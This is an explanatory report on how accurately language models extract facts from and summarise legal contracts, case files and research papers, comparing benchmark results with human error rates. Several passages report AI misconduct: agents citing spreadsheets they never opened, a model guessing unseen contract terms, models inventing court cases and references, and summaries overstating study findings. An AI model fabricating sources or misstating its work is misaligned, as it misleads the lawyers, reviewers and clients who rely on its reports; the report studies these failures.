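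Some of the missing points did matter. One question was whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it could, but left out that in some circumstances the other side had a period to fix the breach. All four products mentioned this. A client who relied on the lawyers' answer might have tried to end the contract too soon.

The products could also miss facts that took more reading to find. One question asked how many lawyers had represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, at a deposition. Page 2 of the transcript lists three. On page 14, two lawyers for the company say that they represent her too, so the correct answer is five, which only Vincent AI gave.

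The lawyers did not know about the test, so they worked as they would for a client, which makes the baseline more realistic in one way. But not knowing also put them at a disadvantage, because they would have written more if they had known they would lose a point for every missing detail. The summarisation result is good evidence that the products include more of what law firms ask for, but weaker evidence that a partner would prefer their summaries to the lawyers'.

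Vendors could withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report, Harvey withdrew from the task on researching company filings, and vLex withdrew from chronologies. A vendor has most reason to withdraw when its score is poor, so the published scores probably overstate the market's overall performance. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one of the vendors.

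Another weakness is the LLM judge, which Vals AI says can't replace an expert grader. Vals AI describes a second review of failing scores, but if nobody reviewed the passing scores in the same way, the remaining mistakes would tend to push scores up. The products tested are also old now. CoCounsel's version dated from August 2024, and Oliver ran partly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Summaries of long case files

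Most of the Vals questions concerned a single document, but a lawsuit can produce dozens. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 American civil rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. It used 20 cases at each of five lengths, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 to 380,000 words.

Each case had a summary by a legal expert, who would have spent one to four hours on it. The team used a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. An LLM judge extracted the values for each item from the expert's and the model's summaries, then compared the two lists. For items with a single value, a partial match earned half a point.

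Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with precision of 66.6 percent, recall of 55.3 percent and an F1 (the combined measure of the two) of 59.1 percent. The prompt had included the checklist definitions, which described what to look for.

The model did well on facts with a single value, with a match score of 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. Its scores on three settlement items were 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so those scores are rough, but the other leading models also scored poorly on these items. Settlements usually appear near the end of the file and are mentioned less often than facts such as the parties.

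Longer cases mainly reduced recall. Between the shortest and longest groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 63.6 to 47.9 percent, while its precision rose from 63.4 to 68.1 percent. One reason is that its summaries grew only from an average of 405 words to 560, while the experts' grew from 470 to 1,339. A summary that much shorter than the expert's will leave a lot out, even if the model has found everything.

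Asking for a longer summary may not raise recall much. GPT-5's summaries of the longest cases averaged 840 words, 50% longer than Gemini's, but their recall was only about three points higher.

Reading the file in pieces helped much more. Dou and colleagues had smaller open models read each case in chunks of 16,000 tokens, answering a separate question for each checklist item and adding to the answers as they went. Recall was about 75 percent, 28.2 points higher than the average of roughly 47 percent for the five best models' summaries. The gain was 36.6 points for settlements and 45.9 for related cases.

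Part of that gain comes from changing the task, since a list of extracted facts doesn't have to be kept short the way a summary does. The method also had a serious drawback, which was that a wrong value tended to stay on the list through the later chunks. The best chunk-by-chunk run had an F1 of only 38.8 percent, compared with 46.9 percent when GPT-4.1 received the whole file and answered one question per item. The longer list could still be more useful to a lawyer who will check every entry.

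### What a score against one expert can show

GAVEL's figures are useful for comparing models on the same cases and for finding the kinds of fact they omit. They don't measure how many of a model's statements are false. A minor motion that the expert left out lowers a summary's precision even if the summary reports it correctly, just as an invented motion would. Gemini's 66.6 percent precision therefore does not mean that a third of its facts were wrong.

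A score of 100 percent is also an unrealistic target. No second expert summarised the cases, so nobody knows what a competent lawyer would score against the first expert. The judge also makes errors. When Dou and colleagues had models and people fill in the checklist from the same summary, agreement with people was 72.2 percent for GPT-5 and 69.2 percent for the best open model, compared with 83.6 percent between people. A summary with all the right facts in different words would probably lose points at this step.

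Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used two experts, and their results show how much the choice of expert matters. They had DeepSeek V3 extract the legal issues that Italian tax courts had decided, such as whether a snail farm that was not yet producing could deduct the VAT on a tractor. The experts, who both had doctorates in tax law, separately listed the issues in the same 20 judgments before they saw the model's lists.

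One expert listed 47 issues and the other 37. The model listed 30, and both experts accepted 28 of those, so its precision was 93.3 percent. Its recall depended on which expert's list was used as the reference: 59.6 percent (28 of 47) against the first and 75.7 percent (28 of 37) against the second. The second expert would have scored only 78.7 percent against the first.

The low recall was partly deliberate, because the prompt asked for the main issues, "typically one or two". The figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 judgments. The 95 percent confidence interval for the lower recall runs from 42 to 85 percent. On all 35 judgments that each expert read, recall was 69.9 and 82.3 percent.

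The gap between people and the model was clearer when they chose the laws and earlier cases that mattered to each issue. The two experts' lists agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 of 97.1 percent, while the model's list scored about 74 percent against either expert's. Most of the model's wrong choices were laws or cases that the judgment did cite but that had little to do with the issue.

Piccioli and colleagues chose a cheap model because they had 328,605 judgments to process, and the whole job cost about $1,150. They expect a stronger model would need fewer workarounds. Nobody would have paid tax lawyers to read all those judgments, so even 60 percent recall is a gain for a searchable database, though it would be hard to accept in a client's own case.

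### Contract review with newer models

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) is the largest recent test of clause extraction. It uses CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which experts have marked 41 types of clause. Four models read each full contract three times and, for each type of clause, either extracted it or reported that it was absent.

The models' accuracy in judging whether a clause was present ranged from 85.6 to 89.0 percent. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate, yet it missed 18.0 percent of the clauses that were present, compared with 11.6 percent for GPT-5.2 and 4.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, the least accurate model.

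This odd ranking arises because accuracy depends mainly on how a model handles clauses that aren't in the contract. The published rates imply that a typical contract contained only about a third of the 41 clause types. Llama reported an absent clause as present 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.1 percent for Gemini.

An LLM judge then compared the extracted text with the experts' version, and found an error in 51 to 57 percent of the clauses that the models had correctly detected. The error rate was 65 to 74 percent for obligations and numerical terms, and 29 to 35 percent for dates and durations.

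Those rates look very bad partly because the judge was strict. It failed an extract that lost an exception, for instance, even if the rest was right. Most of the errors concerned scope, so many of the failed extracts may have covered a little more or less than the experts' passage. A lawyer would care about a lost exception in an indemnity but might not care about a missing half-sentence elsewhere. The difference between the rates for obligations and dates is more informative than the rates themselves, because the same judge applied the same rules to both. CUAD has also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its contracts in training.

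*From Data Room to Report* (2026) describes a tool that a team built with a corporate law firm to sort documents and extract facts when one company buys another. The tool only makes suggestions. Lawyers check the facts, assess what they mean legally and edit the final report.

Contract review also requires judging what a clause means for a client. *XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026) tested this by giving a model one clause of a Japanese contract and asking it for the risks, the points to negotiate and a better wording. The official commentary on the contract supplied three to six expected points per clause. Claude Opus 5.5, then current, covered 48 percent of them. It also graded its own answers, which could have raised the score. However, the expected points came from one drafting committee, and another lawyer might have sensible advice that is not in the commentary.

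Vendors also publish their own tests, which need more caution. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) compared the company's product with general models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 by having an LLM judge choose the better of two reviews. The results show which review the judge preferred, but not the error rate of either.

de la Roche (2025), in *Contract Intelligence*, reports Harvey's test of its own product on more than 4,000 data points. The product scored about as well as contracted lawyers, and lawyers using it beat either alone by 5 percent or more. Harvey's own staff settled the disagreements between the lawyers and the product, so they had a say in what counted as correct.

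The description of the errors is more useful than the scores. When a side letter referred to a main agreement that the model didn't have, the model sometimes guessed that agreement's terms, while lawyers noted that the information was missing. The lawyers' mistakes were mostly one-off slips, such as swapping the buyer and the seller. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a firm could learn which questions to check more easily in a model's work than in a lawyer's.

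### A missed change-of-control clause

A change-of-control clause gives one party rights, such as the right to cancel the contract, if the other party gets a new owner. A company about to buy a supplier needs to know which of the supplier's customers could leave as soon as the deal closes.

Suppose the supplier has 200 contracts and ten of them contain such a clause. The table applies the average rates from Yadav and Gurugubelli's test to this example, but the rates for this type of clause may differ.

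| Model | Accuracy | Clauses missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 0.5 | 36 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 1.1 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 1.2 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 1.8 | 15 |

With GPT-5.2, the lawyer would get a list of about 31 contracts. The lawyer could quickly rule out the 22 false alarms by reading one clause in each. To find the missed clause, however, the lawyer would have to read the 169 contracts not on the list, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. If the missed contract is with the supplier's largest customer, the buyer could pay far too much for the company.

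Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest accuracy in the table but would be the best choice for this job. Recall matters most here because a lawyer can easily correct a false alarm but can't see what the tool missed. High recall isn't enough on its own, though, since a tool that flagged all 200 contracts would have perfect recall and save no work.

ClawdBytes' *Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a change-of-control task from Harvey's open benchmark for legal agents (models that work through a task in many steps). The documents contain nine planted legal issues, and the answer is graded on 57 criteria. An agent passes only if it meets all 57. Harvey reasons that a report that covers eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete".

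Pass rates under this rule are very low. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most tasks, at 7.1 percent, while GPT-5.5 passed 2.1 percent. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, later ran its own version of the benchmark and reported that Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2 percent.

A model can have a pass rate of 14 percent even when most of its work is right. If every task had 57 criteria and a model had an independent 96.6 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all 57 in only 14 percent of tasks. Some failures would not mislead a client, because the criteria cover structure and citations as well as facts. But a lawyer would still have to go through the whole file to find a single missing item.

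Invented content seems much rarer in this kind of work. In a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis found 0.03 material hallucinations per task for GPT-6.2 Astra, or about one in 33 tasks. That figure doesn't measure omissions, which can begin before an agent starts writing. *Parthenon Law* (2026) records agents that dropped required contracts or cited spreadsheets they had never opened.

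### Invented cases

The court sanctions that have made lawyers wary of AI concern a different failure from misreading a document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed court decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge sanctioned them. The lawyers had relied on ChatGPT to supply the law and had given it no document to read.

A model that summarises a lease needs only the lease, while a research tool has to find the right authorities among a vast number of statutes and decisions and then describe them correctly. A firm therefore can't use a model's record of inventing cases to estimate how often it will misread a contract, or use its record on contracts to estimate how often it will invent cases.

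Specialised research tools search a legal database before they answer, which should reduce made-up information. In 2025, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested some of the leading tools. They hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, according to Smart Legal AI's *Before You Sign* (2026), a blog post on contract review. Those figures include both invented cases and real sources that do not support the tool's answer.

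Later results look better. Vals AI tested three legal research tools and ChatGPT in October 2025, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they were at least as accurate as lawyers. But some key vendors did not take part, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor did, then kept its results private. The improvement is probably real, but the published scores can't show how large it is across the market.

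A real citation can still seriously mislead a client. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool could say yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking that the citation exists would not reveal the mistake.

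Models can also invent references even when they have the document. In 50 of the Italian tax judgments, Piccioli and colleagues found that 31 of the 264 references the model extracted (11.7 percent) were hallucinations. Twenty of the 31 were supposed legal principles that the court had not cited or that were not principles. The hallucination rate was 4.7 percent for laws, cases and official guidance.

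These invented references were fairly easy to remove, because every valid reference had to appear in the judgment. A program searched the judgment for each reference the model had extracted and deleted those it couldn't find. It removed 29 of the 31 hallucinations, which left a hallucination rate of 0.9 percent, but it also deleted seven valid references. The two hallucinations it missed were invented decisions whose number and year happened to match figures in the judgment, but which named the wrong court.

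## How accurate is data extraction and summarisation for research?

Researchers were counting their own data extraction errors years before language models existed, so this field has better evidence of human accuracy than medicine or law does. That accuracy is surprisingly low, which makes a model's score of 90 percent look better by comparison.

Most of the evidence comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on one question, such as whether a diet lowers blood pressure, using methods set out in advance. Someone reads each paper and copies the facts the review needs into a standard table: who took part, what treatment they received, what the researchers measured and what they found. If the studies are similar enough, a statistician combines their results into one estimate in a meta-analysis.

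The traditional safeguard is to have two people fill in the table separately, compare their versions and settle the differences. They seldom make the same mistake, so the comparison reveals most errors. The method doesn't help when both people misunderstand a paper in the same way, and it is slow. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a whole review takes 67 weeks on average and costs more than $140,000.

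### How often people make mistakes

Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, searched for every study that had measured human extraction errors and found only six. The highest error rate they report, 50 percent, is the share of reviews in one study that contained any error, not the share of extracted values that were wrong.

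For single values, the best guide in their collection is an experiment that compared people with little, moderate and substantial experience. All three groups made errors in roughly 24 to 28 percent of items, and experience made people faster but hardly more accurate.

Double extraction, in which two people extract the data independently, reduces errors somewhat. In a comparison on 30 trials, having one person extract and a second person check produced about 22 percent more errors than double extraction. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The choice of method barely changed the combined results of the six meta-analyses involved.

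Some of these "errors" are choices that another expert might defend. For example, a paper may report the same outcome at three months and at a year, and a reviewer has to pick one. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared three reviews of hip replacement that had used the same eight studies, with one review serving as the reference. According to Mathes and colleagues, the other two contained inaccurately copied values in 8 to 17 percent of cases, depending on the outcome, and used a different value from the reference review in 8 to 42 percent.

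People have the most trouble extracting numerical results, according to the team's pilot data in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the plan for a trial of extraction software. Similarly, guidance for reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in medicine, treats double extraction as particularly important for outcomes and less so for descriptions of the studies.

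### A model's draft with a person's check

The largest comparison took place within six ongoing systematic reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of extracting data from 63 studies. Either people did all the work, or a version of Claude wrote a first draft and a human reviewer checked it. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which version then judged 9,341 data elements.

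| | Claude's draft, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The 91 percent figure measures the accuracy of Claude's drafts after a person had reviewed and corrected them. The drafts might have been 70 percent right before the reviewer fixed most of the errors, or 90 percent right and barely changed, so readers can't use the figure to predict how accurate an unchecked draft would be.

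The results show that a checked draft can be at least as good as the usual human process, and using one saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The two-point lead in accuracy is small. With an average of about 148 data elements per study, the checked drafts had about 13 errors per study and the human versions about 16. Both had about four major errors per study.

Missing data were the most common error in both groups, which is why precision is so much higher than recall. A reviewer who checks only the values in the draft will therefore overlook most of its errors.

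The two versions agreed on 77.2 percent of the elements and differed on the other 22.8 percent. The error rates of the two methods add up to only 20 percent, so for at least 2.8 percent of the elements the versions differed and the adjudicators accepted both. The reference standard also came from people, and a preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls it "enhanced human data extraction". The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now, so drafts from current models should need less correction.

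### Why models working alone score anywhere from 47 to 100 percent

When nobody corrects the draft, scores vary enormously, mostly because the tests ask for different kinds of facts.

*Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”* (Challener and O’Horo, 2026) criticises a trial that reported perfect extraction. The model, OpenAI's o3, received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as theme, time and place. It could have filled in all seven from the abstract alone, and none required a numerical result.

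*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (2026) reports lower accuracy for four models that extracted 22 fields from each of 91 papers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 56.4 percent of its answers matching the reference exactly, and GPT-5.2 did worst, with 46.5 percent. The models scored 88.9 to 92.9 percent on simple categories, but 2.7 to 15.5 percent on fields that required clinical judgement or facts from several parts of a paper.

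Those lowest scores understate the models' accuracy. All four models scored zero on the field for each paper's main performance measure because the reference recorded it in a different form from their answers. That one field out of 22 takes 4.5 points off the total. Exact matching is reasonable for a sample size, but it can mark correct answers wrong when a fact can be written in several ways.

Accuracy depends almost as much on the instructions as on the field. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) tested three models on 58 trials from six published meta-analyses. They first used one general prompt for all medical subjects, then a separate prompt for each subject that named the outcomes the meta-analysis needed. The table shows recall with each kind of prompt. Risk of bias means weaknesses in a trial's design that could distort its result, such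 as patients knowing which treatment they got.

| Model | Statistical results | Risk of bias | Study details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21.4% → 38.1% | 73.0% → 73.0% | 52.1% → 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.5% → 76.0% | 70.2% → 72.7% | 63.1% → 80.8% |
| Grok-3 | 38.9% → 69.7% | 76.0% → 78.2% | 75.4% → 84.1% |

A trial may report dozens of outcomes, and a general instruction doesn't tell the model which ones the reviewers want. The tailored prompts improved recall most for statistical results and hardly at all for risk of bias, where papers tend to use standard terms like "blinded". Asking a model to review its first answer raised recall by less than two points on average.

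Precision was between 75 and 95 percent throughout and was much higher than recall in most cases. Of about 22,000 errors across all the models and methods, 88 percent were missing fields and 10 percent were wrong values. In one case, a model gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17. An LLM judge did the scoring, but it agreed with human reviewers on 96 percent of a sample of 900 fields, so the pattern is probably sound.

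### The same method at 55 and 96 percent

An open-source extraction system built on GPT-4o gave very different results across sets of trials. The team developed it on trials of insomnia therapy, then tested it on five newer insomnia trials and ten trials of psoriasis drugs. They also ran OpenAI's later o3 model on the five newer insomnia trials.

| Trials | Model | Fields requested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
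| Insomnia, development set | GPT-4o | all at once | 72.3% |
| Insomnia, development set | GPT-4o | four at a time | 54.9% |
| Insomnia, five newer trials | GPT-4o | all at once | 61.6% |
| Insomnia, five newer trials | o3 | all at once | 75.3% |
| Psoriasis, ten trials | GPT-4o | all at once | 84.4% |
| Psoriasis, ten trials | GPT-4o | four at a time | 96.3% |

Requesting four fields at a time gave the best result on psoriasis and the worst on insomnia. This method repeated the request for any field the model left blank. Almost every psoriasis field had a value to find, so repeating the request helped. Many insomnia fields did not apply to a particular trial and should have stayed blank, but the model filled in about 97 percent of them.

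The psoriasis result alone makes the method look nearly perfect, probably because those ten trials were easy. An older model, Claude 2, had also reached 96.3 percent on them, with a person entering the requests by hand.

With the same prompts and five trials, o3 scored almost 14 points higher than GPT-4o. However, o3 was still less accurate on numbers (74.2 percent) than on text (81.7 percent). Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because numbers had to match the reference exactly, while two people judged whether text had the same meaning. Some reference values also came from correspondence with the trials' authors and were never in the papers, so no model could have found them.

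### Elicit

Elicit is a commercial research tool that uses language models to extract data from uploaded papers into tables. Two independent teams tested it in the summer of 2024.

Helms Andersen and colleagues checked data extracted by Elicit and ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) against tables that two people had filled in for three earlier reviews. Each tool made 90 extractions from 30 papers and got about 90 percent right. On the question specific to each review, usually the one that mattered most, Elicit scored 77 percent and ChatGPT 80 percent.

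The team counted an answer with one missing item as correct, reasoning that the tool would replace only the second of two extractors and the first person would already have the missing item. That makes sense for their purpose, but someone planning to use the tool alone needs a stricter count that includes only complete answers. Elicit's answers to the review-specific question were complete in 22 of 30 cases and ChatGPT's in 21.

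Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit's answers with human reviewers' for seven fields in each of 20 trials. Half of Elicit's 140 answers matched the human version or correctly added to it. Another 45.7 percent were partly right but left out something important, and 4.3 percent were different or wrong. Elicit's accuracy was therefore about 96 percent if the incomplete answers count as correct, and 50 percent if they don't.

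Most of the gaps were in the effects of the treatment, where 19 of Elicit's 20 answers were incomplete. Elicit described the study design in more detail than the human reviewer in all 20 cases. The human summaries came from a nursing website whose reviewers may have wanted different details, so some of the material counted as missing may reflect their preferences. Elicit's reading of tables has also improved since then.

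In 2026, Elicit reported 96 percent accuracy for its newer models on methods, participants and interventions. That figure does not cover results, where Bianchi's team had found nearly all the answers incomplete. Elicit also reported a randomised trial in which its tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0 percent over 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. This is a good result and fits the low rate of wrong answers in the independent tests, but it does not count omissions, which were the larger problem in Bianchi's test.

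On its evaluations page, Elicit reports that a customer checked its extractions and found 1,502 correct and nine incorrect, or 99.4 percent accuracy. Even a low error rate can affect many studies. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used Elicit for first drafts in late 2025, which were then checked by hand. The check found discrepancies in about 0.9 percent of fields, but these affected three of the 15 studies.

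### Newer models on numerical tables

The common finding that models are weak on numbers may be going out of date. Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues, in *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, tested four systems on papers about two urine tests for bladder cancer. To compare diagnostic tests, a reviewer needs four counts from each paper:

- true positives, people with cancer whom the test flagged
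- false positives, people without cancer whom it flagged
- false negatives, people with cancer whom it missed
- true negatives, people without cancer whom it cleared

Each system had to extract 16 tables of four counts, one table for each of two tests in each of eight papers. For five of the tables, the paper did not state all four counts clearly enough, so the right answer was "not derivable". Each system did the whole job 20 times, producing 320 answers. An answer was correct only if all four counts were right.

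Claude Opus 4.5 got 313 answers right (97.8 percent), a specialised tool called MedNuggetizer 312, ChatGPT-5.2 308 and Gemini 3 Pro 301 (94.1 percent).

On the five tables without an answer, the systems made one up only once in 400 attempts, partly because the prompt told them to answer "not derivable" if any count was uncertain. With a looser prompt that allowed them to calculate missing counts, the three general models got every available table right in three runs each. But they tried to reconstruct half or more of the ambiguous tables, and some of the reconstructions were internally inconsistent.

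Four clinicians each did the same task once and together got 40 of 64 tables right, or 62.5 percent. The slowest took 145 minutes and got 14 of 16 right, while the other three took 28 to 42 minutes and got eight to ten each. Taking more time seems to have improved accuracy, although four people are too few to prove it. The fastest system typically took about seven minutes.

The comparison puts people at a disadvantage, because a real review would have two extractors who resolve their disagreements. All four clinicians were wrong on two tables, which suggests they interpreted the rules differently from the people who set the reference answers.

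Twenty runs on the same eight papers are also weak evidence of how the systems would do on other papers. Thirteen of Gemini's 19 wrong answers concerned a single table, which it got right in only seven of 20 runs. A few more papers with tables like it would have lowered Gemini's score a great deal.

Wrong counts in that table changed the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, by as much as 25 percentage points. In most of the other failures, the summary measures did not change, probably because the system had answered "not derivable" instead of giving numbers. Wrong counts are harder for a reviewer to notice than an empty table.

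### What one wrong number can do

People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. The standard deviation describes how much individual patients differ, while the standard error describes how precisely a trial has measured an average, and gets smaller as the trial gets bigger. Papers often print either one after a "±" sign.

Suppose a trial of a pain treatment has 50 people in each group. The treated group's average score is 2 points better, and the standard deviation is 10. Reviewers who want to combine trials that used different pain scales divide the difference by the standard deviation to get a standardised effect:

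2 ÷ 10 = 0.2

Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The standard error of each group's average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size:

10 ÷ √50 = 1.41

If someone enters 1.41 in the field for the standard deviation, the standardised effect becomes:

2 ÷ 1.41 = 1.41

(The two values of 1.41 match by coincidence.) An effect of 0.8 counts as large, so a weak treatment now looks very effective. The mistake multiplies the effect by the square root of the group size, which is about 7 here and would be about 14 with 200 people per group.

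Suppose also that a meta-analysis combines this trial with four others of the same size and true effect. Each trial contributes four values: the difference, the standard deviation and the sizes of the two groups. With one wrong value out of 20, the extraction is 95 percent accurate, but the combined effect, weighted by each trial's precision, is about 0.40, twice the true figure.

The mistaken standard deviation of 1.41 would be much easier to miss if the five trials used different pain scales, because their standard deviations would vary anyway. On a single scale, it would be easy to spot beside four of about 10.

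Real mistakes usually do less damage. Mathes and colleagues report that a statistician checked one Cochrane group's reviews and found errors in half of them. About 23 percent of the errors were misinterpretations such as this one. Every error in handling the data changed a combined result, but none changed a review's conclusions.

Another team in their collection got less reassuring results when it rechecked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. It counted an error when the standardised effect was off by more than 0.1, which would be half of the treatment's true effect in the worked example. In 63 percent of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had such an error. The team then recalculated ten of the affected meta-analyses in full, and the combined result was also off by more than 0.1 in seven of them.

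### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Many people who use models for research only ask for summaries of papers, not tables of extracted data. A summary can report every number correctly and still overstate what the study found.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim. A hypothetical trial might report that "62 percent of the patients who took the drug slept better".

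- A generic statement drops the number and applies the result to a whole category: "Patients who take the drug sleep better."
- A change to the present tense turns a result about one group in the past into a continuing fact: "The drug improves sleep."
- A recommendation turns a finding into advice: "Doctors should offer the drug to patients with insomnia."

The most common change was from a statement with a number to a generic one. The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with at least one of these broad claims. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one.

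| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad claim across the whole experiment compared with a plain request. The word "accurate" may have led the models to make firmer statements, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. A user who adds such an instruction is therefore more likely to get a broad claim, and would be wrong to trust the summary more.

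The odds of a broad claim were about 39 times higher for Llama 3.3 70B than for the original abstracts, and 9 times higher for ChatGPT-4o. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but ChatGPT-4.5, which came out after ChatGPT-4o, had odds only 2.4 times those of the abstracts.

Setting the temperature to zero rather than 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76 percent. Temperature had a far smaller effect on accuracy in Roig's tests of question answering. People working in a chat window usually can't change the setting, though, so this finding is of little use to them.

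The human-written summaries used for comparison came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise new research for doctors, and covered the same 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, that ratio would mean that 83 percent of the models' summaries did, so it should not be read as "five times as often". The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves.

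This comparison used article summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It didn't include Claude, so it left out the models that had overgeneralised least on the abstracts. Among the models tested, the odds ratio for overgeneralising, relative to the experts, ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek.

The method also counts some harmless sentences. Summaries often use the present tense as a matter of style, and "the drug improves sleep" may be justified after a large, careful trial. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the summary went beyond the source, not whether the evidence supported the broader claim. Recommendations are the most worrying of the three changes, because a doctor might act on advice that the researchers deliberately avoided giving.

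Overgeneralising seems to be much less of a problem in extraction, where the model has to fill a narrow field. In the meta-analysis benchmark, Li and colleagues classed only 1.2 percent of errors as overgeneralised, such as when a model reduced "1:1 computer-generated list" to "randomized".

All ten models in the summary experiment date from March 2025 or earlier, so its rates may not apply to current models. Unsupported claims were still the worst problem in *Faithful by Design*, the small test of trial summaries that included a 2026 model.

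## When is an error rate too high for professional work?

Many of the scores for medical, legal and research documents fall between 70 and 90 percent. One common view is that this is too low for professional work, because fixing that many errors takes longer than doing the job by hand. HRExaminer, a human resources website, supports this view with an example from around 1980, when an office that updated military manuals bought a machine to scan printed pages into text. The machine got about 80 percent of the letters right. Correcting the rest took longer and cost more than the old method, and the staff gradually stopped using the machine.

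HRExaminer also rates language models as 80 to 84 percent accurate, but it got those figures by having chatbots score one another, so they aren't evidence of the models' actual accuracy. The argument doesn't depend on these figures, and its arithmetic is sound.

### How errors add up over a document

At 80 percent per letter, only about a third of five-letter words come out right, because all five letters have to be right at once. The same multiplication applies to the facts in a summary. Suppose each fact has a probability p of being right and the errors are independent, so that an error in one fact makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Then:

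probability that all n facts are right = pⁿ

The table gives the results for documents with 20 facts each.

| Accuracy per fact | Expected errors per document | Documents with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

At 90 percent accuracy per fact, about seven documents in eight contain at least one error. For 95 percent of documents to be free of errors, each fact would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time. That rises to 99.9 percent for a longer document with 60 facts, which is about the number of claims in an average summary from Epic's hospital tool.

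The formula works only for scores that count single facts. An error-free rate of 90 percent is already the share of whole documents without errors, so raising it to the power of 20 would make no sense. Precision and recall need separate calculations.

### When errors cluster

In practice, errors are often not independent. A badly scanned contract may cause many errors, while a simple one causes none. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it leaves more documents without any.

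Suppose a model extracts 20 facts from each of 100 documents and gets 90 percent right overall, making 200 errors. If the errors are independent, about 12 documents have no errors. But if 80 of the documents are easy (98 percent accuracy) and 20 are hard (58 percent), about 53 have no errors. There are still 200 errors in total, but 168 are in the hard documents.

Errors seem to cluster more in some tasks than in others. In the emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues studied, GPT-4 made about 1.2 errors per summary. If those errors had fallen at random, about 30 percent of the summaries would have had none. The actual share was 33 percent, so clustering made very little difference.

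Performance can be much more uneven. In *Beyond evaluation*, Covidence, which makes software for systematic reviews, describes a feature it built to exclude irrelevant studies automatically. The feature kept 98.6 percent of the relevant studies on average, but this ranged from 65.7 to 100 percent across individual reviews. A team at the bottom of that range would have lost about a third of the relevant studies, and Covidence decided not to release the feature.

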